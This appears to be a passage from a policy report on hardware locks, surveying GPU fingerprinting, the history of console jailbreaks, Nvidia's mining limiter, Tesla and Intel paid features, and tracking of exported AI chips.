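Every GPU in the test was also in the record. The method always picked the closest match, so it would have matched an unregistered GPU to one of the 24 as well. A real verifier would need to reject any GPU whose distance from its closest match exceeds some limit. Tee and Happel found that GPUs were well separated overall, but runs on the same GPU occasionally varied a lot, which would make this limit hard to set.

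Recording enough seeds looks manageable. Checking a GPU every week for five years would take 260 seeds, and running each seed eight times before sale would occupy the GPU for about 1 hour and 40 minutes. But the recorded results have to stay valid for all five years, and Tee and Happel did not test the effects of temperature, transport, repeated power cycles or age. Gassend and colleagues could cancel most of the effect of temperature by comparing loops on the same chip, but nobody has shown that a similar correction works for the order in which GPU units reach a counter. Tee and Happel suggest modelling the changes or recording each GPU under several conditions, which would take more factory time.

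The largest uncertainty is whether an owner could imitate the GPU in software. An owner can run the function with as many seeds as they like, and at 2.9 seconds per run, one GPU would produce about 30,000 examples a day, more than Rührmair and colleagues needed to predict a 64-stage arbiter PUF with 99.9% accuracy. The comparison is only suggestive, because a GPU is far more complicated than an arbiter PUF and returns a long list of numbers instead of one bit. But the experiment measured how distinct the fingerprints were, which does not rule out imitation, because arbiter PUFs also gave distinct responses that could be predicted.

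The imitation would also have to be fast enough to pass as the real GPU. Tee and Happel worry about an owner who speeds up the function itself, by rewriting it or running the GPU above its normal clock speed. Saving 1% of 2.9 seconds would gain 29 milliseconds, enough for a signal to travel through about 2,900 km of optical fibre and back. The owner could then move the GPU that far without making its reply late.

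Tee and Happel propose developing many fingerprinting functions and keeping some in reserve, so that an owner who has learned to imitate the known ones can't be sure of passing the next check. The verifier would have to run the reserve functions on every GPU before sale, because it could not trust a first fingerprint taken after the owner had the chip.

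## Game consoles: twenty-five years of locked hardware in customers' homes

Console owners have been attacking the locks on their machines for decades, whereas GPU fingerprints are new and little tested. Consoles are designed to run only software their makers have licensed. Makers often sell the hardware at or below cost and recover the money from games. Slides from CHES (2002), a conference on cryptographic hardware, list what Microsoft needed to prevent on the first Xbox: copying, cheating, emulation on PCs, and owners turning a subsidised console into an ordinary PC.

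The table gives the dates of two breaks for each of five consoles. The first break is when outsiders first publicly showed their own code running in a part of the system that the maker had reserved. The decisive break is one that the maker could not fully undo by updating consoles it had already sold.

| Console | On sale from | First break | Decisive break | Weakness behind the decisive break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
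| Xbox | November 2001 | May 2002 (6 months) | May 2002 (6 months) | A shared key crossed an exposed bus |
| Xbox 360 | November 2005 | December 2006 (13 months) | August 2011 (69 months) | A fault made a start-up check fail |
| PlayStation 3 | November 2006 | January 2010 (38 months) | December 2010 (49 months) | Sony's signatures gave away its private key |
| Switch | March 2017 | December 2017 (9 months) | April 2018 (13 months) | A flaw in permanent start-up code |
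| Xbox One | November 2013 | 2024, partial (over 10 years) | March 2026 (148 months) | Two faults in permanent start-up code |

### The first Xbox: one key for every console

The first Xbox started by running 512 bytes of secret code stored inside a support chip. This code decrypted the next program, the bootloader, with a 128-bit key that was the same in every console. Microsoft also put a decoy version of the code, with the wrong key, in a memory chip that anyone could read. But the real code had to travel unencrypted from the support chip to the processor, over a bus that Microsoft assumed was too fast to tap.

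In *Keeping Secrets in Hardware*, Huang (2002), a student at MIT, describes tapping this bus with a homemade adapter that cost about $50. Commercial analysers for the bus cost more than $25,000. The adapter took three weeks of spare time to make, including five days waiting for a factory to produce the board. Anyone with the key could write a bootloader that the console would accept, because the only other check was for a fixed number near the end of the file.

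Huang recommended a digital signature, so that the console would hold only a public key and tapping the bus would not reveal the key needed to sign new software. Checking a signature would have needed more than 512 bytes. By the time Huang published, a hacker called visor had found a way to avoid the key. The secret code began by following unencrypted set-up commands from the readable memory chip, and altered commands could make it skip the decryption.

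Microsoft could not change the secret code in consoles it had already sold. Later consoles had new code that hashed the bootloader before running it, but Microsoft built the hash from a cipher unsuited to hashing. Attackers found that they could alter the bootloader without changing its hash.

In *17 Mistakes Microsoft Made in the Xbox Security System* (2005), Michael Steil of the Xbox Linux Project argued that the system failed partly because Microsoft used it to block copied games, amateur software and Linux all at once. People who wanted only to run Linux therefore had to break the same protection that stopped piracy.

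### The Xbox 360: fuses against old firmware

For the Xbox 360, Microsoft moved the first start-up code and the keys into the main processor, gave each console its own key, and encrypted the most sensitive memory. It also used fuses for anti-rollback protection, which stops owners from reinstalling old firmware with known flaws.

Suppose someone finds a flaw in firmware version 5. The update to version 6 permanently burns one more fuse in the processor. At each start, the console compares the number of burned fuses with the number recorded in its firmware, and does not run version 5 again. This is stricter than AMD's versioned keys, which let old server firmware run but stop it from passing as new.

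Fuses don't protect a console whose owner never installs the update. In December 2006 a hacker demonstrated at a conference in Berlin that a flaw in the 360's hypervisor let outsiders run their own code. Microsoft repaired the flaw in January 2007, and the full details became public the next month, but consoles with the old firmware remained vulnerable. Microsoft could only make the update hard to refuse, by requiring it for online play and including it with new games.

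Running copied games required no such flaw, because the console relied on its disc drive to report whether a disc was genuine. In 2006 people began altering the drives' firmware to report copied discs as genuine. Microsoft hardened later drives, and attackers responded with much more expensive research. 3mdeb's *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* (2019), recounting a talk by the Microsoft engineer Tony Chen, describes people who bought several consoles, scraped a chip away layer by layer, and worked out where to drill to disable its protection. Later owners could then disable it with little more than a drill.

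The decisive attack on the Xbox 360, the Reset Glitch Hack of 2011, was a form of fault injection. A brief pulse on the processor's reset line made a comparison between two hashes give the wrong result, so the console accepted altered software. The hack's developers reported that about one attempt in four worked, and a small added circuit (a modchip) could restart the console until one did. Prado's *Breaking the console* describes an earlier, cruder form of fault injection, in which unlicensed game makers used a voltage spike to shut down the lock chip in early Nintendo consoles.

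The fuses could not prevent this, because the fault affected the code that did the checking. Microsoft changed later bootloaders and motherboards to make the attack harder, but owners of older consoles could keep using it.

### The PlayStation 3: a number that never changed

Sony sold the PlayStation 3 with an official option to install Linux, which ran under a hypervisor that kept Linux away from games. In January 2010 George Hotz used Linux together with a fault attack to get past the hypervisor. Sony removed the Linux option in an update that April. Owners who refused the update lost online play, and some sued.

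That December a group called fail0verflow, whose members wanted Linux back, showed that Sony had been signing its software incorrectly. Sony used ECDSA but gave every signature the same secret number k, which should be fresh each time. Two signatures made with the same k also share the same r, so

s₁ = k⁻¹(z₁ + rd) mod n and s₂ = k⁻¹(z₂ + rd) mod n.

Subtracting the second from the first removes the private key d:

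k = (z₁ − z₂) / (s₁ − s₂) mod n.

Once k is known, d = r⁻¹(s₁k − z₁) mod n. In a toy example with n = 23 and r = 4, two files have hashes of 10 and 3, and their signatures have s values of 3 and 20. Then k = 7/(−17) = 5 and d = (3 × 5 − 10)/4 = 7, where division means multiplying by the inverse modulo 23.

TEE.fail required watching a processor's memory to learn k, but anyone with two of Sony's signed files could calculate Sony's signing key on a home computer. Once the key was public, signing unlicensed software took almost no effort per console.

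Sony issued an update in January 2011 with new keys and correct signatures. It could not reject every old signature without breaking games that customers already owned. Consoles with older firmware remained vulnerable, and Sony corrected the start-up code only in later models.

### The Switch: a flaw that left the factory in silicon

A boot ROM is the first code a processor runs, and the manufacturer fixes it in the chip. This prevents attackers from altering the code, but it also prevents the manufacturer from repairing it. In April 2018 Kate Temkin and others published a flaw called Fusée Gelée in the boot ROM of the Switch's Nvidia processor. A recovery mode accepted data over USB without properly checking its length, so an attacker could send a message long enough to overwrite other memory and take control before the console had verified any software.

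Nintendo had sold nearly 18 million Switches by the end of the previous month, and no update could repair them. The processor had fuses that could replace a few boot ROM instructions, but only at the factory. Nintendo used them to correct new consoles from mid-2018, then moved to a revised processor in 2019. By 2020, modchips were using fault injection to open these models too.

The flaw helped even people who never modified a console, because one unlocked console was enough to copy a game for everyone. TechSpot's *Nintendo Switch 2 jailbreaking is here, with homebrew, modding, and reverse engineering* (2026) reports that major Switch games often reached emulators, programs that imitate a console on a PC, almost as soon as they went on sale.

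### How Microsoft designed the Xbox One

Microsoft designed the Xbox One on the assumption that its owner was the attacker. *Guarding Against Physical Attacks* (Chen, 2019) explains that Microsoft could not trust anything read from the console's flash storage, hard drive or memory. According to 3mdeb, Microsoft assumed that attackers would expose every pin and tamper with every connection. It trusted only the inside of the processor, where the circuits were too small to modify economically.

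Microsoft wanted a physical attack to cost more than ten games, or about $600. Under the break-even rule, this means it wanted c, the cost per console, to exceed v, the value of opening one. This target would deter an owner who expected to copy eight games but not one who expected to copy 30, worth $1,800 at $60 each. It also does not account for someone who needs just one open console to extract games for other people.

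A small security processor inside the main chip checks each stage of start-up and records its hash, much like a PC's TPM. It also uses fuses to block rollback to older software. Each stage can use only the keys it needs, and later stages cannot access an earlier stage's keys. All consoles share the key that decrypts the first bootloader, but only the boot ROM can use it. Other keys are unique to each console, so extracting them from one does not unlock other consoles.

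The processor decrypts a game from the disc or drive, then encrypts it again with a different key before writing it to memory. Huang had warned that encrypting the first Xbox's bus would increase its power use more than tenfold, but by 2013 Microsoft and AMD could build fast encryption hardware into the processor. The operating system sits in signed, read-only files that an update replaces as a whole, and 3mdeb notes that a full restart therefore returns the console to a trusted state.

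Microsoft also designed the console on the assumption that any one layer could fail. RE//verse's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026) explains that the keys change with the software, so breaking one version does not let an attacker decrypt the next. The console can also prove to Microsoft's servers what software it is running, and the servers can refuse an old version. Only the boot ROM cannot be replaced in this way.

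In 2016 Microsoft added a developer mode that let owners, for a small registration fee, run home-made software and emulators on an ordinary console, though not alongside retail games. This removed the motive Steil had described, because hobbyists no longer had to defeat the piracy protection to run their own programs.

### Ten years, then twelve

In a 2019 abstract, Chen claimed that hackers had not managed to enable piracy or cheating on the Xbox One or PlayStation 4 in nearly six years. However, people had been running copied games on PlayStation 4s with old firmware since 2018. The Xbox One's record was better, but in 2024 an exploit called Collateral Damage gave owners control of part of its software, and researchers extracted decrypted games. One of the exploit's developers said in the forum thread *Microsoft's 'unhackable' Xbox One has been hacked by 'Bliss'* (crtasm) that they did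 not consider it a proper hack, because it never reached the host operating system that controls the rest of the software.

Markus Gaasedelen presented a complete break of the Xbox One, called Bliss, at the RE//verse conference in March 2026. It targeted the security processor's boot ROM, which contains only about 19 KB of executable code. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* lists its defences, including random delays to disrupt an attacker's timing, disabled debugging connections and hardware that kept parts of memory separate.

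The attack used on the Xbox 360 would not work on the Xbox One because Microsoft had closed off the reset line, according to press coverage quoted in Schneier (2026), *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked*. Gaasedelen instead disturbed the processor's voltage to cause two faults. One stopped the boot ROM from switching on its memory protection, and the other diverted it into code that Gaasedelen had supplied. Each worked about 1% of the time, so both worked together about once in 10,000 attempts. Finding the right timings had taken millions of attempts.

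The next table uses an invented figure of one second per attempt. It shows how long a modchip would need each time the owner switched the console on, and how much the maker would gain by making each fault rarer.

| Chance of each fault | Chance of both | Average wait | Wait for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 100 | 1 minute 40 seconds | 5 minutes |
| 1% | 1 in 10,000 | 2.8 hours | 8.3 hours |
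| 0.1% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 11.6 days | 35 days |

When both faults succeed, the attacker controls the console before it has checked any signature, and can decrypt every later stage of its firmware. Microsoft cannot repair the affected consoles. It could stop accepting that model on its online service, but this would also shut out honest owners.

The attack applies to early Xbox One hardware. Microsoft strengthened later versions, and Weston (2018), in *Hardening With Hardware*, advertised protection against such faults in the Xbox One X. TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked* (2026) describes Bliss as impractical for widespread use but valuable for studying the firmware and preserving games. As of October 2026, hackers had not yet broken into the successor consoles, the Xbox Series X and S, according to Barr (2026) in *There's Only One Way the PS5 Jailbreak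 Wars Can End*.

### The contest over updates in 2026

Sony had less success securing the PlayStation 5. In September 2026 hackers released Relapse, a jailbreak, which removes a device's software restrictions. It exploits a flaw in the web browser as its first step and works on firmware versions 7.00 to 13.60. Sony had replaced version 13.60 only about two weeks earlier. TechSpot's *A new PS5 jailbreak works on almost every firmware version* (2026) reported that most consoles then in shops were still vulnerable, that the process took under a minute, and that a jailbroken console could run a game released the same month.

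Bug bounties, which pay people to report flaws privately, had not stopped hackers from talking about them publicly. *PS5 Might Have A Real And Dangerous Jailbreak Coming Soon* (Parreno, 2026) reports that a hacker called Jordy submitted two PlayStation 5 flaws to the bounty service HackerOne. Someone else had already reported them, so Jordy would not be paid, and announced that the exploit would soon be public.

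Sony made version 14.10 compulsory for online features. On 19 October a hacker called Gezine showed that it had been broken, but did not release the method, and Sony issued version 14.20 two days later. The cycle continued in December. GamesRadar+'s *New PS5 system update arrives days after hacker teases new jailbreak* reports that Sony released version 14.40 shortly after another hacker claimed to have finished a jailbreak for 14.23. Jailbreak enthusiasts were telling owners not to update. Each owner has to choose between updating for new games and online play and keeping the older version for a possible jailbreak.

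The Switch 2 went on sale in June 2025, and its first public jailbreak came 16 months later. TechSpot reports that Sammy Hajhamid produced it in about two weeks with Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Codex worked directly on a console, and a remote-controlled gadget pressed the power button whenever the console crashed. The jailbreak starts from a flaw in SmileBASIC 4, a programming tool for the earlier Switch, and disappears when the console restarts. It could alter games and back up saves but could not run copied games, according to *Nintendo's Switch 2 Console Has Been Jailbroken In Record Time* (Parreno, 2026).

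SmileBASIC 4 soon disappeared from Nintendo's American and European shops. On 10 November, 19 days after the jailbreak appeared, a system update closed the hole. *Switch 2 Supposedly Jailbroken Via Software-Only Exploit* (Doolan, 2026) quotes the developer OatmealDome, who explained that flaws in individual games still exist but no longer give access to the rest of the system. The attack had not touched the boot ROM, so Nintendo could repair every console that went online. Still, the attack took only a single two-week effort by one person, and AI tools may make such repairs necessary more often.

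### Bans as a second line of defence

After the lock has failed, a maker can still penalise an owner by refusing online service. In November 2009 Microsoft cut modified Xbox 360s off from Xbox Live, and press estimates ranged from 600,000 to a million consoles. Sony can permanently ban both accounts and consoles, and Harper (2026) warns in *A New PS5 Jailbreak Is Here* that banned owners can lose access to games bought as downloads.

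Nintendo went further in its written terms. In May 2025, a month before the Switch 2's release, it changed its American user agreement to say that it may make a console permanently unusable, in whole or in part, if the owner bypasses its protections. In June, people who had used the MIG Switch, a cartridge that can hold copies of earlier Switch games, found their new consoles banned from Nintendo's online services. The banned consoles could still play games offline, but their owners could not download games or use the online shop. Some Switch 2 cartridges contain only a key to a download, so those did not work on a banned console.

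This kind of ban depends on detecting copied cartridges. Each genuine Switch cartridge carries its own certificate, which the console presents when it goes online. If two consoles present the same certificate, Nintendo can infer that somebody has copied the cartridge, but not who copied it. A seller can copy a game and then sell the original to an innocent buyer. In 2025 one buyer of second-hand games reported being banned and had to show Nintendo evidence of the purchase to get the ban lifted.

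Owners objected that Nintendo was claiming power over a machine they had paid for, and that it both made the accusations and ruled on them. A ban stays with the console, so a cheater can sell the console to someone who doesn't know it is banned. In Brazil, the São Paulo consumer-protection agency Procon-SP challenged the terms that let Nintendo disable a console.

A ban deters an owner who compares costs only if

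c + pL > v,

where p is the chance of detection and L is the loss from a ban. In an invented example, a copying device costs $60, saves its owner $300 on games and risks a ban that would cost $450. Nintendo would have to catch more than 53% of such owners to make copying a bad bargain. If the device saves $600, even certain detection is not enough. An owner who never goes online faces almost no risk at all, so a ban works best on people who want to play against others or buy downloads.

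### How much delay is worth

The Xbox One succeeded if judged by how long it delayed attackers. Microsoft stopped making it in 2020, more than five years before Bliss. One commenter in the forum thread argued that a delay of even one year would have been a success, and that protecting the whole console generation was a triumph.

The design deserves part of the credit, but we can't tell from the record how much. People also had less reason to break the Xbox, because developer mode gave hobbyists what they wanted and many Xbox games were also available on PCs, which are easier to copy from. The PlayStation 3's history fits this explanation, since its worst breaks came after more than three years in which owners could install Linux. *In the Age of Jailbroken Consoles* (Barr, 2026) links the recent effort against the PlayStation 5 to anger at Sony's plan to stop making discs for new games by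 2028. That anger may explain some of the enthusiasm, but people would want free games even without it.

Delay suits console makers because a game earns much of its money soon after release. A game might, for example, make half of its lifetime sales in the first month, half of the remainder in the second, and so on. Delay would help less with a limit that matters equally in every month of a machine's five-year life.

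| Time before the lock fails | Share of game sales protected | Share of a constant five-year need protected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 50% | 1.7% |
| 3 months | 87.5% | 5% |
| 12 months | 99.98% | 20% |
| 5 years | Almost 100% | 100% |

Under these assumptions, Sony would gain a great deal by preventing people from copying a new PlayStation 5 game for three months, even if hackers eventually broke every firmware version. For someone who needed a limit to hold for the full five years, three months would cover only 5% of that time.

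## Features locked after sale: Nvidia's mining limit and Tesla's paid options

A console runs only programs that its maker has approved, while a graphics card runs whatever its owner likes. In February 2021 Nvidia tried to limit what its cards could do. Its new GeForce RTX 3060 was designed to run games at full speed but mine Ethereum, then the most profitable cryptocurrency to mine on a graphics card, at about half speed. This is the closest precedent for a limit on what a general-purpose processor may compute. The limit lasted 20 months. During that time Nvidia accidentally released a driver that disabled it, and miners later found a way around it on most cards.

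Tesla and Intel locked features that owners could pay to unlock. Their locks only had to check whether the owner had paid, whereas Nvidia's had to detect how the owner was using the device.

### Why Nvidia slowed its own cards

In early 2021, one RTX 3090, Nvidia's fastest gaming card, could earn a miner about $15 a day. *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware* (Smith and Cutress, 2021) describes how professional miners bought cards by the pallet, sometimes straight from distributors, and gamers found empty shelves. Nvidia's *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* announced the mining limit as a way to get cards to gamers. It also introduced separate mining cards with no display outputs.

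Smith and Cutress thought Nvidia also wanted to keep miners' used cards from competing with its new gaming cards. After an earlier mining boom ended, miners had flooded the market with used cards, which hurt Nvidia's sales of new ones. Mining cards without display outputs could not compete with new gaming cards when resold. But miners counted on reselling their cards to gamers, so they had a reason to prefer ordinary gaming cards.

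### How the driver recognised mining

Ethereum miners raced to find a number that, when hashed together with data from a new block of transactions, gave a result below a set threshold. Xing (2025), in *Exploration of Cryptocurrency Mining-Specific GPUs in AI Applications*, explains that each attempt made 64 reads from a data set of about 4 GB. The result of one read determined where to look next. Each read fetched 128 bytes, so one attempt needed

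64 × 128 = 8,192 bytes.

Xing lists the CMP 170HX, one of Nvidia's mining cards, at 164 million hashes per second (MH/s). That rate requires about 1,340 GB of data per second, or 90% of what the card's memory can deliver. A card mining Ethereum therefore spends nearly all its time fetching small pieces of data from unpredictable places, unlike a card running games or most other programs. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle to GeForce RTX 3080*, considered Ethereum mining easy to distinguish from other workloads and had not seen anything else trigger the limit on an RTX 3060.

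Nvidia said little about its detector except that the driver, the software through which a computer controls the card, looked for "specific attributes" of Ethereum mining. The company could not limit cards it had already sold, because their owners could keep using older drivers. For the RTX 3060, Nvidia's Brian Del Rizzo promised a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Confirms GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining Limiter Was Accidentally Deactivated*. The card checked that Nvidia had signed both the firmware and the driver, so a miner could not delete the detector from a driver and load the altered version.

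Smith and Cutress warned before the launch that miners needed to hack only one driver, because the same file would then work on every RTX 3060. In the break-even rule for attackers, the one-off cost F might be high, but the cost per card, c, would be almost nothing.

The limit worked at first. Legit Reviews' *EVGA GeForce RTX 3060 Black Video Card Review* measured a mining speed of about 22 MH/s. The reviewer tried to confuse the detector by starting games before or after the mining program, but this slowed mining further.

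### A genuine driver without the limit

The limit failed within weeks without an attack, because in March 2021 Nvidia released a test driver, version 470.05, that included code meant for internal development. Legit Reviews' *Mistake Enables Full GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining* reports that the driver raised the mining rate from just under 22 MH/s to just under 42. Running the memory faster than its normal speed raised it to 50 MH/s, enough to recover the card's $329 list price in about 62 days.

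The card accepted the driver because Nvidia had signed it. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*, noted that the driver had no expiry date, so miners could share and use it indefinitely. Some checks remained, including one on the card's connection to the computer, and the driver did not run on Linux, which large mining operations preferred.

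Nvidia restored the limit in a later driver, but owners of existing cards did not need to install it. In May 2021 the company began making RTX 3060 cards with new firmware that blocked drivers without the limit, much as the Xbox 360's fuses blocked old firmware. It extended the limit to new RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards, which it labelled "Lite Hash Rate", or LHR. In Wuebbling's *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers*, the company predicted "more GeForce cards at better prices" for gamers.

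The revised limit lasted longer. The RTX 3080 Ti went on sale in June 2021 and mined at about 57 MH/s, and Notebookcheck reported that the accidental driver did not remove the limit. But in August, the mining program NBMiner recovered up to 70% of the full rate on limited cards. Klotz (2021) reported in *RTX 3060 Ti LHR Receives a 35% Hashrate Boost in NBMiner* that an RTX 3060 Ti went from 30 to 40.5 MH/s. Another program, T-Rex, used the remaining capacity to mine a second cryptocurrency at the same time.

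NiceHash, a company that sells mining services, released a full unlock of Nvidia's mining limit in May 2022. Tom's Hardware tested it on an RTX 3080 Ti, and the card's mining rate rose from 77 MH/s to between 108 and 110 (*Nvidia's LHR Limiter Has Fallen, But Gamers Shouldn't Worry*). The starting figure is about 70% of the full rate, so it probably already included a partial bypass. The unlock did not work at first on two newer cards with a third version of the limit, but on 19 May NiceHash announced that it could recover 90% of their performance (TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Unlocks 90% of LHRv3 Restriction for NVIDIA GPUs* (2022)).

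| Date | Card | What changed | Rate before (MH/s) | Rate after (MH/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | RTX 3060 | Launch with the limit | – | 22 |
| March 2021 | RTX 3060 | Nvidia's accidental driver | 22 | 42 |
| June 2021 | RTX 3080 Ti | Launch with the revised limit | – | 57 |
| August 2021 | RTX 3060 Ti | Partial bypass | 30 | 40.5 |
| May 2022 | RTX 3080 Ti | Full bypass | 77 | 108–110 |
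| October 2022 | RTX 3080 Ti | Nvidia drops the limit | – | 112 |

Ethereum stopped using mining in September 2022. The next month, Nvidia removed the limit in driver 522.25 without mentioning it in the release notes. TechPowerUp interpreted the removal as an attempt to clear unsold stock in *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022).

### Did gamers get more cards?

Wilson (2022), in *GPU Prices and Cryptocurrency Returns*, models the most that a miner will pay for a card as

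price = a × H × E × T,

where H is the card's hash rate, E is the price of ether (Ethereum's currency), T is how long the miner expects to use the card, and a is the ether earned per unit of hash rate. Halving H therefore halves what the card is worth to a miner.

Suppose a gamer would pay $800 for a card that is worth $1,200 to a miner at full speed. These figures are invented.

| Share of full mining rate | Value to the miner | Who outbids the other |
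|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1,200 | Miner |
| 50% | $600 | Gamer |
| 70%, after a partial bypass | $840 | Miner |

A partial bypass can thus defeat the limit's purpose, and so can a rise in the price of ether. If the price doubles, the half-speed card is again worth $1,200 to the miner.

Card prices stayed high after the limit arrived. Wilson found that new RTX 30-series cards resold for 154% to 257% of their launch prices between June and September 2021. For each 1% rise in the price of ether, the price of the RTX 3080 rose by 0.22% and that of the RTX 3060 Ti by 0.19%, which suggests that miners still influenced card prices. But Wilson had no prices from before the limit and did not separate limited cards from unlimited ones. Prices might have been even higher without the limit.

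Supply figures are no clearer. Over 80% of the GeForce cards of this generation that Nvidia shipped in one quarter of 2021 had the limit, according to its *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2022 Results*. TechSpot's *Nvidia's quarterly revenue reaches an all-time high of $6.5 billion* took this as a sign that most cards had gone to gamers, but miners were buying limited cards too. One miner quoted in PC Gamer's *Miners say Nvidia's cryptocurrency limiter hasn't deterred them from buying GPUs* had 95 cards, about 20 of them limited, and another had nearly 30 limited cards.

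NiceHash claimed that the limit "did not discourage miners at all", though it had a commercial interest in mining. Two of the miners said they had bought limited cards because these were easier to find than unlimited ones. Some buyers evidently preferred unlimited cards, so the limit may have left a few more limited cards for gamers. It did not push miners towards Nvidia's mining cards for long. Sales of the mining cards reached $266 million in the same quarter, below the $400 million Nvidia had expected, and Xing reports that they had fallen to $24 million two quarters later.

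By the time of the full unlock in May 2022, card prices were already falling and some models sold at or below list price. An RTX 3080 Ti would have needed nearly a year of mining to pay for itself. Lower profits were already discouraging miners from buying cards, which was the purpose of the limit, so Tom's Hardware expected the unlock to make little difference to gamers.

### Recognising forbidden work

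At first, Nvidia's detector missed cryptocurrencies other than Ethereum. Legit Reviews earned about $3.30 a day mining Ravencoin on a limited RTX 3060, compared with about $2.30 mining Ethereum. Tom's Hardware's *Despite Nvidia's Anti-Mining Lock, RTX 3060 Can Still Earn Up To $7* reported that two other coins earned about $6.50 a day in a test. By June 2021 the limit also slowed Ravencoin and at least two more coins, but Notebookcheck reported that it still missed Conflux.

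Billy Tallis, in a comment under Smith and Cutress's article, argued that Nvidia's hard problem was working out what a program is for, not making a secure lock. Permitted and forbidden programs can use the same operations, so telling them apart is much harder than measuring clock speed, which a processor can easily do for itself. Intel uses that measurement to prevent owners from running some chips too fast. Tallis compared detecting mining to writing antivirus software, and expected the detector to cause little trouble only because few people then used gaming cards for other heavy computing.

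Any such detector trades missed cases against false alarms. Suppose it examines a million jobs, of which 10,000 are forbidden. The table gives invented results for three settings.

| Setting | Forbidden jobs caught | Forbidden jobs missed | Permitted jobs slowed by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive (catches 99%, 5% false alarms) | 9,900 | 100 | 49,500 |
| Medium (catches 95%, 1% false alarms) | 9,500 | 500 | 9,900 |
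| Cautious (catches 80%, 0.1% false alarms) | 8,000 | 2,000 | 990 |

Even at the medium setting, more than half of the jobs the detector slows are permitted ones, because they are so much more common than prohibited jobs. A gamer might tolerate an occasional slow evening, but a company whose week-long calculation ran at half speed would want compensation.

Ethereum mining was also unusually easy to recognise, because every miner had to produce hashes the network would accept and could not change the calculation unless the whole network changed too. Owners have more freedom to alter most other computing jobs. Training an AI model and using a finished one both consist largely of multiplying matrices, and an owner can reorganise either job without anyone else's agreement. This would make the licences proposed for AI chips harder to enforce if they depended on recognising what a chip was computing.

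A maker that restricts an operation for everyone doesn't need a detector. Nvidia did this on its CMP 170HX, which sold for $4,000 to $5,000 in 2021. The card kept its fast memory for mining but ran ordinary 32-bit arithmetic at about 1/32 of the speed its chip could reach. Xing tested a workaround that other owners had published. Nvidia had slowed an instruction that multiplies and adds in one step, but not separate multiplication and addition. Software that avoided the combined instruction ran more than 15 times faster, at about half the chip's full speed.

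The workaround required changes to software but not to the card. It could not restore 64-bit arithmetic, which scientific simulations need, and Xing knew of no method that could. A restriction on basic operations can therefore resist workarounds, but it also blocks every legitimate program that needs those operations.

### Tesla's paid options

Tesla builds some features into every car of a model and charges the owner to switch them on. These include rear heated seats, which cost $300, and faster acceleration. The car's computer only has to check which options Tesla has enabled, so it needs no detector. The check depends on a hardware root of trust, a secure processor inside the AMD chip that runs the car's entertainment system.

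*Jailbreaking an Electric Vehicle in 2023* (Werling, Kühnapfel and colleagues, 2023) describes how a team from the Technical University of Berlin and an independent researcher defeated this root of trust with a fault attack. They could run their own software on the car's computer and unlock some of the paid features, including the heated seats. They also extracted the key that identifies the car to Tesla's service network (HKCERT's *Tesla infotainment jailbreak unlocks paid features, extracts secrets* (2023)). An attacker could also read the owner's personal data, according to TechSpot's *Researchers jailbreak Tesla using unpatchable AMD hardware flaw* (2023).

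Tesla could not fix the flaw with an update because it was in the processor. The attack required physical access to the car's computer and some background in electronics, according to cur.at's *Tesla Jailbreak Unlocks Theft of In-Car Paid Features* (2023). An owner has physical access, but may not want to take apart an expensive car to save $300. A miner could unlock 100 graphics cards with one download, whereas someone unlocking 100 cars would have to open each one.

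The attacker also has to repeat the fault whenever the computer restarts. But VicOne's *Tesla Jailbreak Unlocks Features via Firmware Patching and Voltage Glitching* points out that switching on a feature may require changing only the car's settings, not its firmware, so an unlocked feature could outlast the attack. Tesla could still compare a connected car's settings with its sales records, just as console makers check consoles for modifications when they go online.

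### Intel On Demand

Intel's On Demand scheme let companies that bought fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon server processors pay to activate locked circuits that speed up particular kinds of work. Such a lock can succeed even if it is possible to break, because these customers have more to lose than a gamer or a car owner. A company that bypassed the lock on thousands of servers would risk a lawsuit and its relationship with a major supplier, and one unhappy employee could report it.

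The scheme appears to have ended for commercial reasons. Intel archived the scheme's public code in November 2025, and Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative* reported in February 2026 that the company was discontinuing it. The newer Xeon 6 processors do not offer it, and HotHardware's *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model* attributes the scheme's end to its unpopularity. Intel had dropped a similar scheme for a consumer processor about 15 years earlier, after a hostile reception. TechRadar's *Widely panned is an understatement* explains that buyers generally expect to use everything in the hardware they have paid for.

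## Locating exported AI chips: signal timing, fleet software and law

Tesla and Intel let buyers pay to unlock features, but the US government wants to enforce a limit that buyers can't pay to lift. Since 2022, it has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China and some other countries. But the chips work equally well in any country, and smugglers have moved some to China from countries that can legally buy them.

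A server in a known place can test a chip's location by timing how quickly the chip returns a signed reply to a message. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply shows the chip is nearby. The test fails if the owner extracts the chip's signing key, and it can't show who is using the chip. In December 2026 Congress was close to voting on a law that would let regulators demand such tests. Nvidia had also announced that it would require some foreign customers to use its tracking software.

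### The scale of the smuggling

In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips, and pointed out that one of the company's Grace Blackwell systems weighs nearly two tonnes. *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 Huang told a Senate committee that smuggling was happening, and blamed leaks in a vast supply chain.

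Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), described the supply chain to Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?*. American companies design most of the AI chips sold abroad, but the chips are made in other countries, where American investigators can't easily reach them. A chip may then pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller, and each sale is a chance to divert it. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) used trade and company records to trace likely routes into China, including purchases by universities and shipments through South-East Asia.

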